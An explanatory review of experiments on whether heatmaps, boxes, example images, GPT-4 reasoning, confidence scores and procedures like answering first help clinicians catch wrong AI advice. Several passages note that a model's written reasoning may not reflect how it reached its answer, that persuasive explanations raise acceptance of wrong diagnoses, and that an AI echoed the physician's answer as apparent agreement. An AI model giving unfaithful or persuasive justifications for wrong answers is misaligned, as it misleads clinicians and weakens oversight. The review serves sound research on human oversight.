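The most common type of explanation in medical imaging highlights part of the image. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, colours the areas that most influenced the model's output. Some systems draw a box instead. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, warns that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the output but not why. If a heatmap has a bright patch over the lower left lung, the doctor still can't tell from it what the model detected there or whether it was a sign of disease.

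Other systems show the patient's image beside a typical example of the suggested disease, so the doctor can judge whether the two look alike. Language models can also write out their reasoning step by step, from the findings to the diagnosis, though the model may not have reached its answer that way.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) distinguish three properties of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects the model's real reasoning, correct if its factual claims are true, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have any one of these without the others. A checker mostly notices how plausible an explanation is. With enough knowledge and time, the checker can also test whether it is correct, but usually can't test whether it is faithful.

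### Heatmaps that revealed a flaw

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians would reject a model whose explanations showed that it was relying on the wrong thing. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants were given the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of each patient with acute respiratory failure, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. On two cases without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

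Participants then judged six cases with an AI's ratings. For three cases the ratings came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or older. About half the participants also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. In one case the University of Michigan describes, the highlighted areas were outside the lungs and the patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

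The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps therefore reduced the loss by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be due to chance.

If the heatmaps had led clinicians to disregard the biased models completely, accuracy should have returned to about 73%, a gain of around 11 points. The confidence interval rules out a gain that large, but not a smaller one, even one that recovers half the loss. But the heatmaps also added 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they especially helped clinicians spot a flawed one.

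Sarah Jabbour, the lead author, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Here, clinicians had to notice that the model had relied on bone, then realise that bone density is related to age, not infection. Some may have taken highlighted ribs for an imprecise mark on the lung behind them. Those who spotted the problem still had to diagnose the patient without help, and a bad reason for a diagnosis doesn't prove that the diagnosis is wrong.

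The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. An accompanying editorial warned that usual clinical time pressures would probably make such errors worse.

### Boxes compared with example images

A well-drawn box around a plausible spot gives the checker less reason to object than a heatmap computed from a flawed model, which can reveal the flaw. In 2022, researchers in the United States compared boxes with example images in an experiment on 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Most of the 220 participants were still in training. The researchers reused the eight chest X-rays from Gaube and colleagues' experiment, again with incorrect advice on two of them.

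The physicians opened each X-ray before they saw the advice, which supposedly came from an AI that performed about as well as experts. Some saw boxes around the regions the suggestion was based on. Others saw a typical image of the suggested disease, with text saying that the AI had found it similar to the X-ray. All the physicians could accept, edit or discard the suggested diagnosis.

Physicians given correct advice were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When the advice was incorrect, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few readings with wrong advice to detect a real one.

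These results work out to an overall accuracy of about 76% with boxes and 71% with example images. The boxes' advantage came entirely from readings where the advice was correct, and physicians shown boxes would have done about as well by copying every suggestion. A hospital that compared only the averages would miss this and choose the boxes.

Every group in the experiment received advice with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes or example images made physicians easier to mislead than a diagnosis alone would have. In Gaube and colleagues' follow-up experiment, highlighted regions had helped doctors who weren't radiologists, but only when the advice was correct.

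#### Faster agreement

Physicians spent less time on advice that came with boxes than on advice that came with example images. They took an average of 19.0 versus 22.7 seconds when the advice was correct, and 19.6 versus 23.5 seconds when it was wrong. The researchers also calculated how strongly each physician's answer agreed with the AI per second of consideration. This measure, which they call "simple trust", was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong.

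They interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without verifying it. Part of the difference could arise because an example image and its text take longer to look at than a box. It is more worrying that physicians were not measurably slower when the advice was wrong, with either kind of explanation. If they had been checking the explanations closely, we would expect them to hesitate more over the wrong ones.

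The physicians' opinions didn't reflect this. They rated suggestions with boxes and suggestions with example images about equally useful, and the kind of explanation didn't measurably affect their confidence in the final diagnosis.

Part of the problem may be how the researchers made the explanations. Three radiologists prepared them all to resemble the output of a high-performing system, even those for wrong diagnoses, so a box for a wrong diagnosis could look as careful as a box for a right one. When the AI suggested pneumonia in one healthy chest, 6 of 28 physicians shown a box gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 shown an example image. When the AI called a rib fracture a nodule, the box group did better, with 6 of 27 right compared with 2 of 31. Both differences could be due to chance.

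#### Displayed confidence

Each suggestion also came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, doctors who weren't radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the score was 80% or higher, while radiologists did so only if it was below 80%. The researchers suggest that the less specialised doctors found boxes especially persuasive when the score was high, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of example images when the score was low.

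These results are weak evidence about whether a confidence score helps people catch errors. The researchers chose the scores at random, so a high score didn't mean the advice was more likely to be right. They also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical example images when the score was high, so the physicians may have been responding to the pictures instead of the number. The scores had no measurable effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

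### Heatmaps on altered mammogram categories

Pesapane's own mammography experiment, which AuntMinnieEurope describes, had a much more encouraging result. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked unaided in the first round, saw an AI's suggested category in the second, and saw both the category and a heatmap in the third. The researchers had moved 30% of the suggested categories up or down by one step without telling the radiologists.

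For half of the altered cases, readers saw the AI's category before deciding. They adopted the AI's wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. For the other half, readers decided first and then saw the AI's category. They changed a correct decision to match the wrong category in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%) without heatmaps and 31 of 180 (17.2%) with them.

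If the heatmaps caused these reductions, they prevented about half of the errors. But every reader used the heatmaps last, when seeing the same mammograms for the third time and using the AI for the second. By then, they may have learned to read the images better or become warier of the AI. A group that repeated the AI round without heatmaps would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. After statistical adjustment, heatmaps were associated with 0.56 times the odds of following a wrong category that appeared first, a noticeably smaller effect than the ratio of about 0.38 from the raw counts.

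The heatmaps may also have given readers a clue that the advice was wrong, one that a real AI mistake would not provide. The researchers changed the AI's category after the model had analysed the image, and they probably left the heatmap alone. If so, the heatmap still reflected the model's original assessment, and a reader might have seen a "suspicious" category beside a heatmap with little highlighted. When a model makes its own mistake, the same faulty analysis produces both the category and the heatmap, so they are more likely to agree.

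Less experienced readers improved most in absolute terms. With heatmaps, the share of altered cases in which they followed the category shown first fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced readers started at 30.0% and still followed it in about one in six altered cases with heatmaps. These comparisons are tentative because each experience group had only two readers. In addition, half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in screening.

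Another experiment found much less benefit, even though its order would also have favoured heatmaps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but only to 88.5% when the heatmap was added. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review. These averages cover all the scans, so they could hide a larger effect on the scans the AI got wrong. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, at low risk of bias.

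Pesapane later warned in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that heatmaps can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing, and recommended that residents treat them as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance.

### Correct explanations for wrong answers

A wrong diagnosis can come with an explanation that is mostly true. For example, an AI might suggest pneumonia because there is a hazy patch in the right lung. If the patch is there but has another cause, a doctor who checks the explanation against the X-ray will find that the two match.

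Kayser and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how much this matters. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The AI named one finding per X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Participants said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present, or absent.

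The researchers told participants that they were using four different AI models, but all four used the same image classifier. They varied the order of the conditions and offered double pay to the top 20% of participants. Three experienced radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was on a seven-point scale. These ratings let the researchers separate wrong answers with poor explanations, which they call "revealing", from wrong answers with good explanations, which they call "misleading".

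Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only written explanations were about 7 points less accurate than those who saw both text and heatmaps, and about 6 points less accurate than those who saw only heatmaps. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong answer when it came with a relatively correct written explanation than when it came with no explanation.

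Participants also agreed with the AI more often overall when it gave only a written explanation (67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanation types). When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, this helped them do about 6 points better with text alone than with heatmaps or the combination.

Combining text with a heatmap worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the answer (a good explanation for a right answer or a poor one for a wrong answer), raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When they didn't match, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination lowered it by 3.9, though the 3.9-point drop was just short of statistical significance.

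Doctors can't use this result directly, because nobody at the hospital knows in advance which answers are wrong, but developers can check how often a system's wrong answers come with good explanations. In Kayser and colleagues' data, wrong answers generally had much less correct explanations than right ones, which is encouraging. But the researchers chose their cases to cover the full range of explanation quality evenly, so mismatches between the quality of answers and explanations may be more or less common in a hospital than in the experiment.

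Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them catch errors. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, even behind no explanation. They also guessed that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had set both to the same accuracy. A hospital that chose an interface by asking its doctors which they liked might well choose the one that made them worst at catching errors.

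#### Better arguments and more expert readers

Two newer experiments suggest that good explanations are most dangerous for people who can't evaluate them. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging experiment in which better reasoning from a language model made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that ten readers interpreted 100 cases alone and then with a model's reasoning.

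Better reasoning from the model was associated with 1.71 times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, and expertise was associated with 0.54 times the odds. But reasoning quality wasn't randomly assigned. A model may write its best arguments for wrong diagnoses that are close to the right one, and readers might have accepted those whatever the quality of the reasoning.

The other experiment is the one on skin conditions, in which plain-language explanations misled laypeople when the AI was wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) also tested 153 primary care physicians. The AI systems gave a prediction and a confidence score, either alone or with similar images, heatmaps or written explanations. Clinicians did best without these additions, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in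 Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).

Orson Xu, the lead author, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. Xu's own data provide good support for the claim that explanations can mislead beginners. The best evidence that they can help experts comes from an experiment with radiologists.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

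In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 real cases each to 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, with any mistakes left in.

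The first group saw a short answer with little or no explanation. The second saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. The third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the main results. Where the last column has two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and the second is for wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations.

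| Output shown | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 75.0%, 69.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points | 36.7%, 20.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 69.6% |

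Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). This is good evidence that these radiologists diagnosed more accurately with GPT-4's step-by-step output than with no AI. Spitzer and colleagues go further and say the radiologists benefited mainly because the reasoning helped them judge whether the output was correct, so they could follow good advice and override bad advice.

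The override rates support that interpretation only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning overrode 69.6% of wrong diagnoses, while those who saw a short answer overrode between 69.4% and 75.0%. The reasoning added about 125 words to read but did not raise the override rate above that for short answers. This result contrasts with a press statement from LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, which warned that short answers can foster misplaced confidence.

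#### Where the extra accuracy came from

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning still scored 7.2 points higher than those shown short answers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). If they weren't catching more errors, most of the difference probably came from cases that GPT-4 got right.

One reason is that GPT-4 diagnosed more cases correctly when asked to reason step by step (16 of 20) than when asked for a diagnosis alone (15 of 20). Radiologists adopted about 90% of the correct diagnoses, so one more correct case in 20 could raise their accuracy by up to about 4.5 points. The actual gain would be smaller, because some radiologists would have solved that case despite a wrong suggestion.

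Radiologists were also more willing to adopt correct diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, mainly when the explanation contained a mistake. In those cases, agreement was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with short answers. When the explanation was correct, agreement was almost identical, at 90.8% and 90.1%. Radiologists who were carefully checking each step should have been more hesitant about faulty reasoning, so the higher agreement looks more like persuasion, which led to the right answer because the diagnosis happened to be correct. However, the two formats produced faulty explanations on different cases, so the difference could also come from the cases themselves.

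Spitzer and colleagues checked whether differences in GPT-4's accuracy explained their result. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the short answer. They then compared only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. Accuracy in these cases was 89.6% with short answers, 95.8% with lists, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 77.6% without AI, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The researchers point out that this restriction removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. With accuracy that high, GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all the remaining cases, so they provide little evidence about catching errors.

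Length is harder to rule out. The step-by-step reasoning was three times as long as the short answer, and radiologists may have read the case more carefully, or been more impressed, because there was more text. Length can't explain why the reasoning also beat the list, which was slightly longer than the reasoning. When the researchers adjusted for output length, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time taken, the reasoning's advantage over the short answer shrank from 7.2 to 2.5 points. But the format largely determined the output's length, so a statistical adjustment can't cleanly separate their effects. A better test would add a group that saw a long output with no reasoning, such as background information on the suggested disease.

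#### The list of five diagnoses

When the AI's list of possible diagnoses put a wrong one first, radiologists overrode it only 20% to 37% of the time, even though every item had a justification. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second. We might have expected a list to help, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

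Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, which discourages doctors from thinking of others. That could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list, but not why they so often chose the wrong one from it. Comparing several options may have made the top one seem fairly chosen. The wrong diagnoses also came from different cases in each group, and some may have been more believable than others.

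The groups were small, so one could have had better diagnosticians by chance. A wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 counted as "overridden" whenever the radiologist gave a different one, even if that one was also wrong. The count also includes wrong diagnoses that the radiologist would never have considered, with or without an explanation. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting its correct diagnoses than they gained by correcting its mistakes.

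### When an explanation can help

Explanations can raise the catch rate if those for wrong answers are noticeably worse than those for right ones. How much worse they need to be depends on how checkers respond. Suppose experts catch 50% of wrong answers when there is no explanation, 70% when the explanation has a visible flaw and 40% when it looks sound. If a share *p* of wrong answers come with visibly flawed explanations, the catch rate is:

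catch rate = 70% × *p* + 40% × (1 − *p*)

This exceeds 50% only if *p* is more than one third. If a tenth of wrong answers had visible flaws, the catch rate would be 43%, and the experts would catch more errors without explanations. A developer who improves a model's writing without improving its diagnoses could lower *p*, and the same experts would then catch fewer errors.

Experts can spot a flaw in an explanation only if they have the relevant knowledge. The biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came with heatmaps that a radiologist might have found absurd, but most hospital clinicians aren't radiologists. Developers could make such flaws easier to see by describing in words what the model relied on. "This prediction relied mainly on bone density" would be easier to reject than a coloured patch on a collarbone, provided that the statement accurately described what the model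 had done.

Checkers also need to look at the explanation and have time to evaluate it. Researchers in intensive care have used eye tracking to test whether checkers look. Kayser and colleagues' participants took 36 seconds per X-ray with no explanation and 43 seconds with both text and a heatmap. The difference is small for one image, but it adds almost 12 minutes over 100 images, and a busy department may not allow for that.

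An explanation is more useful if it gives the checker evidence that doesn't depend on the wrong answer. A model asked only to justify its answer will usually do so, whether or not the answer is right. The heatmaps in Pesapane's experiment may have provided such evidence by accident, if they still showed the model's original analysis after the researchers altered its category. Designers could provide it on purpose by showing the strongest evidence against a diagnosis beside the evidence for it, or by having a second model criticise the first, as in the critique and debate methods that alignment researchers study.

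## Whether confidence scores and changes of procedure help

A confidence score takes less time to read than an explanation, and developers can test it by counting how often the system is right at each score. Hospitals can also change how doctors use the software without changing its output, for example by making them record their own answer before they see the software's.

### What a calibrated score tells a checker

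A system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Of 100 answers marked 80% confident, 80 should be right. If only 60 are right, the system is overconfident.

If a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 answers a confidence score of 80%, about 20 of them will be wrong, and they will have the same score as the right ones. A checker can use the scores to see which groups of answers contain more errors, but not which answers are wrong. Suppose a calibrated system marks 900 cases as 95% confident and 100 cases as 60% confident. It will get about 45 of the first group wrong and about 40 of the second. A hospital that sent only the low-confidence cases to a specialist would leave more than half of the errors unchecked.

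Scores can also be calibrated on average but misleading for particular kinds of case. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to its readings of 200 X-rays, half of them straightforward and half with a possible abnormality behind the heart. If it is right on 95 of the straightforward ones and 65 of the others, it is right on 160 of the 200, which is 80%. A radiologist who knows about this difference should trust an 80% score less when the possible abnormality is behind the heart.

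To catch a confident mistake, the checker needs evidence that the AI lacked or misread, and has to weigh it against the score. Suppose an AI gives a patient an 80% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 4 to 1. The doctor has a blood test result that the AI didn't have, and among patients like this one, that result is eight times as common in those without pneumonia as in those with it. The odds fall to 4 to 8, or a 33% chance, so the doctor should reject the AI's diagnosis even though nothing was wrong with its score.

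### How radiologists used an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first issued in 2023, tested how well specialists do this weighing. The researchers had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients and estimate the probability of each abnormality, sometimes with the AI's probabilities on the screen and sometimes without. They took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

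The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, and seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. But their accuracy didn't measurably improve, and they took about 4% longer. They did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range.

Someone who combines evidence correctly should, on average, never do worse for having more of it. To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a model that works in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), where independent pieces of evidence add up:

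log-odds with AI = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds from own reading

For correct updating, *b* and *d* are both 1, and "AI's evidence" includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had. On its own, this caution would have lost them some of the AI's benefit but could not have made them worse than they were unaided, because they would still have moved in the right direction. The harm came from another mistake. In the model that best fitted their answers, they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

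#### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A patient's X-ray shows a hazy patch that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds rise to 6 to 9, so the radiologist correctly estimates 40%. The AI has detected the same patch and nothing else, and it also reports 40%.

The radiologist has learned nothing new about the patient and should stay at 40%. If the radiologist treats the AI's report as separate evidence, the patch counts twice. The odds become 1 × 6 × 6 to 9, or 4 to 1, and the estimate doubles to 80%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, which give the AI too little weight, the estimate would still rise, but only to about 53%.

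When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, though correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

This is good evidence that specialists don't combine probabilities well without help, but it doesn't give a catch rate, because the experiment used a real AI's output with no planted errors. No group saw a plain yes or no, so the experiment also can't show whether probabilities worked better than a bare answer. Yu and colleagues, who found that experience didn't predict who gained from AI, analysed the same data, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

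#### Scores shown with wrong advice

A confidence score helps people catch more wrong advice only if they resist that advice more when the score is low. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, which tested a new assessment of organisational decision-making, found only weak evidence of this. Participants were right 45.1% of the time when wrong advice came with low confidence and 40.4% when it came with high confidence. The difference could be due to chance or to the different scenarios used in the two conditions.

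Showing doctors how uncertain an AI is can also make them trust it more. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they could see how uncertain the AI was, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are an improvement only if the physicians still noticed the bad outlines, and trust ratings and review times don't measure that.

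The most encouraging result is from the follow-up to the Qazi trial, in which showing physicians the model's benchmark accuracy and colour-coded ratings raised their scores. The physicians saw both together, so either could have caused the improvement.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If an AI's suggestion changes how a doctor reads a case, one remedy is to hide the suggestion until the doctor has recorded an answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while the other eight answered first and could revise after seeing it.

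The researchers looked separately at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, since the correct answers there were more reliable. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its output from the start were right 62% of the time, and those who answered first were right 66% of the time. When the AI was right, the figures were 96% and 94%. In both cases, the difference between the two procedures is small enough to be due to chance.

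If these effects are real, answering first raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI's advice is wrong and lowers it by 2 points when the advice is right. It would therefore raise average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and the AI in this experiment was wrong about 6% of the time. At that error rate, a hospital using this procedure would catch more of the AI's errors but have slightly lower average accuracy, which could still be worthwhile if those errors were especially harmful.

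There is stronger evidence that answering first weakened the AI's influence. The software put a red flag on any finding that the AI scored at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 20% of findings as present when the score was just below the cutoff and 48% when it was just above. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Both groups could also see the scores, so a difference of a few points in the score should have mattered much less. Turning a confidence score into a flag may add to the problem.

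Answering first seems to work mainly because people keep their first answers, including wrong ones. The veterinary radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, including about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%), but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 (10%). They gained 139 correct answers and lost 82, but could have gained 1,384 by always accepting correct advice.

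Doctors who answer first aren't always so reluctant to change their answers. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first, but they switched to the model's answer far more often than the dermatologists did, whether it was right or wrong. Some of Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists overturned correct judgements they had made unaided two weeks earlier.

#### When the AI goes second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested whether it mattered if the physician or the AI went first, using 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians diagnosed written cases and recommended next steps. They scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored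 8.9 points higher when the AI went first than when they did (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This trial had no planted errors, so it mostly measures what physicians lose by taking less of a good system's advice. It also revealed a problem with letting the AI go second, because the software could see the physician's answer even though it was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 29 cases for each order, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI went second and 3% when it went first. A physician could easily mistake this for independent agreement and count the same evidence twice. Hospitals can avoid the problem by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the physician's.

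#### Time and cooperation

The extra step may add little time. The veterinary radiologists averaged 191 seconds per image when they answered first and 189 when they didn't, though individual speeds varied too much to rule out a real difference. In the physicians' trial, answering first added 57 seconds to cases that took about ten minutes, but this could be due to chance. Among participants who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

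Those participants were 6 of the 43 physicians assigned to answer first. Some had pasted the case into the AI without giving their own answer. A hospital would therefore need software that hides the advice until the doctor has answered. Doctors may resent such software, since the veterinary radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for only 17% of images, while the other radiologists found it useful for 36%.

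Experiments with lay participants give mixed support for having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Fogliato and colleagues describe two such experiments. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong advice if they answered first. In the other, by Green and Chen, answering first improved predictions only marginally.

### Telling readers whether the AI's result stays on file

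Doctors may agree with an AI partly to protect themselves. If a patient turns out to have cancer, a record that the radiologist overruled a correct warning could look bad in court. *Can incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and Dibble, 2023) tested whether radiologists would disagree with the AI more freely if they believed no such record would exist.

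Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results from a fake AI that labelled 4 cancers normal and 8 healthy patients abnormal. The researchers told them in one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. The researchers randomised the order of those two sessions and left out one radiologist who had doubted the cover story.

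| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI called them normal | Healthy patients sent for a scan when the AI called them abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Deletion reduced needless scans by 5.5 percentage points, a statistically significant drop but only about two of the 40 readings. The reduction in missed cancers could be due to chance. Deletion undid only a small part of the harm that wrong advice caused.

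Boxes seemed to help radiologists miss fewer cancers, but the session with boxes always came last, so practice could explain the improvement. The boxes also appeared only when the AI called an X-ray abnormal, so the cancers it missed had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images left the radiologists with more attention for these cancers.

When the AI was correct, the radiologists were more accurate in all three AI conditions than without it, so deletion did not remove the benefit of good advice. The study measured follow-up decisions and confidence, but it doesn't report any effect on reading time. The larger drawback would probably come later, because a hospital that deletes its AI's results can't investigate how an error happened or count the errors its doctors catch. The radiologists also knew that nobody would sue them over these readings, so a real record could have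 a stronger effect.

### Withholding advice in selected cases

Developers can also program a system to withhold advice that is likely to do harm, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers have mostly evaluated it in simulations, which assume that a doctor who gets no advice on a case will perform as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians.

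The AI scored how likely each patient was to have each of three conditions, the same ones as in the team's earlier heatmap experiment. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A random half of the clinicians saw all the AI's scores. For the others, the researchers replaced the wrong scores with a message that the model "defers to you". The results below are for the conditions that the AI got wrong.

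| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores stopped the clinicians from giving unnecessary treatments, but they still missed as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong scores. They may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians, so familiarity with the tools may not explain the difference.

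The researchers decided which scores to withhold by checking them against the correct diagnoses. A working system couldn't do this, so it would have to rely on something like its own confidence. It would still show its confident mistakes, and it would withhold more correct scores than the experiment did. Only about 11% of the scores withheld in the experiment were correct, so the results show little about how much benefit clinicians would lose in practice from not seeing correct scores.

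Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a hospital used the AI's probability to decide who should handle each case. In the best arrangement for one common finding, the AI alone would decide about half of the cases, even if missing the finding were very harmful, and radiologists would decide most of the rest without seeing the AI's output. This might well improve average accuracy, but it has a serious drawback for oversight because nobody would check the cases on which the AI was most confident.

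*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) proposes sorting findings by whether the radiologist is likely to disagree with the AI. Radiologists would have to answer yes or no on urgent findings where the software predicts disagreement. Findings where it predicts agreement would go into the report automatically unless someone removed them. In a simulation with data from a Vietnamese hospital, this reduced the workload by 4.8%. The researchers did not test it with radiologists. Software that learns from past agreement could also learn from cases where the radiologist wrongly agreed with the AI, and similar errors would then get less scrutiny.

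### Requiring a written reason

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI on a critical finding. They did not test this, and it could easily backfire. In an annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people corrected fewer errors when corrections took more effort, and requiring reasons only for disagreement would make disagreeing take more effort.

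A hospital that wants to catch more errors should ask doctors for a reason before they accept the AI's advice, or before they either accept or reject it. The reason would have to cite something in the case, since a doctor could otherwise copy the AI's own explanation. According to Fogliato and colleagues, research on related measures, such as making people wait for the advice or ask for it, found that they made people rely less on AI and perform better, but decisions took longer. People also trusted the AI less and were less willing to work with it. Most of this research used lay participants, and specialists with a long queue of patients may well write the same stock phrase each time.

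### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures by how strong the evidence is that they help people resist wrong advice. All the figures come from specialists or practising clinicians.

| Measure | Main experiment | Result with wrong advice | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each recommendation and stating the system's accuracy | Follow-up to the Qazi trial, 72 physicians | Overall score 7.6 points higher, with errors in half the cases | Ratings must fall when the advice is wrong |
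| Withholding wrong advice | Jabbour and colleagues, 259 clinicians | Accuracy 55% instead of 50% | Missed treatments stay high, and a real system can't identify all its errors |
| Answering first | Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists | Accuracy 66% instead of 62% | Accuracy with correct advice 94% instead of 96% |
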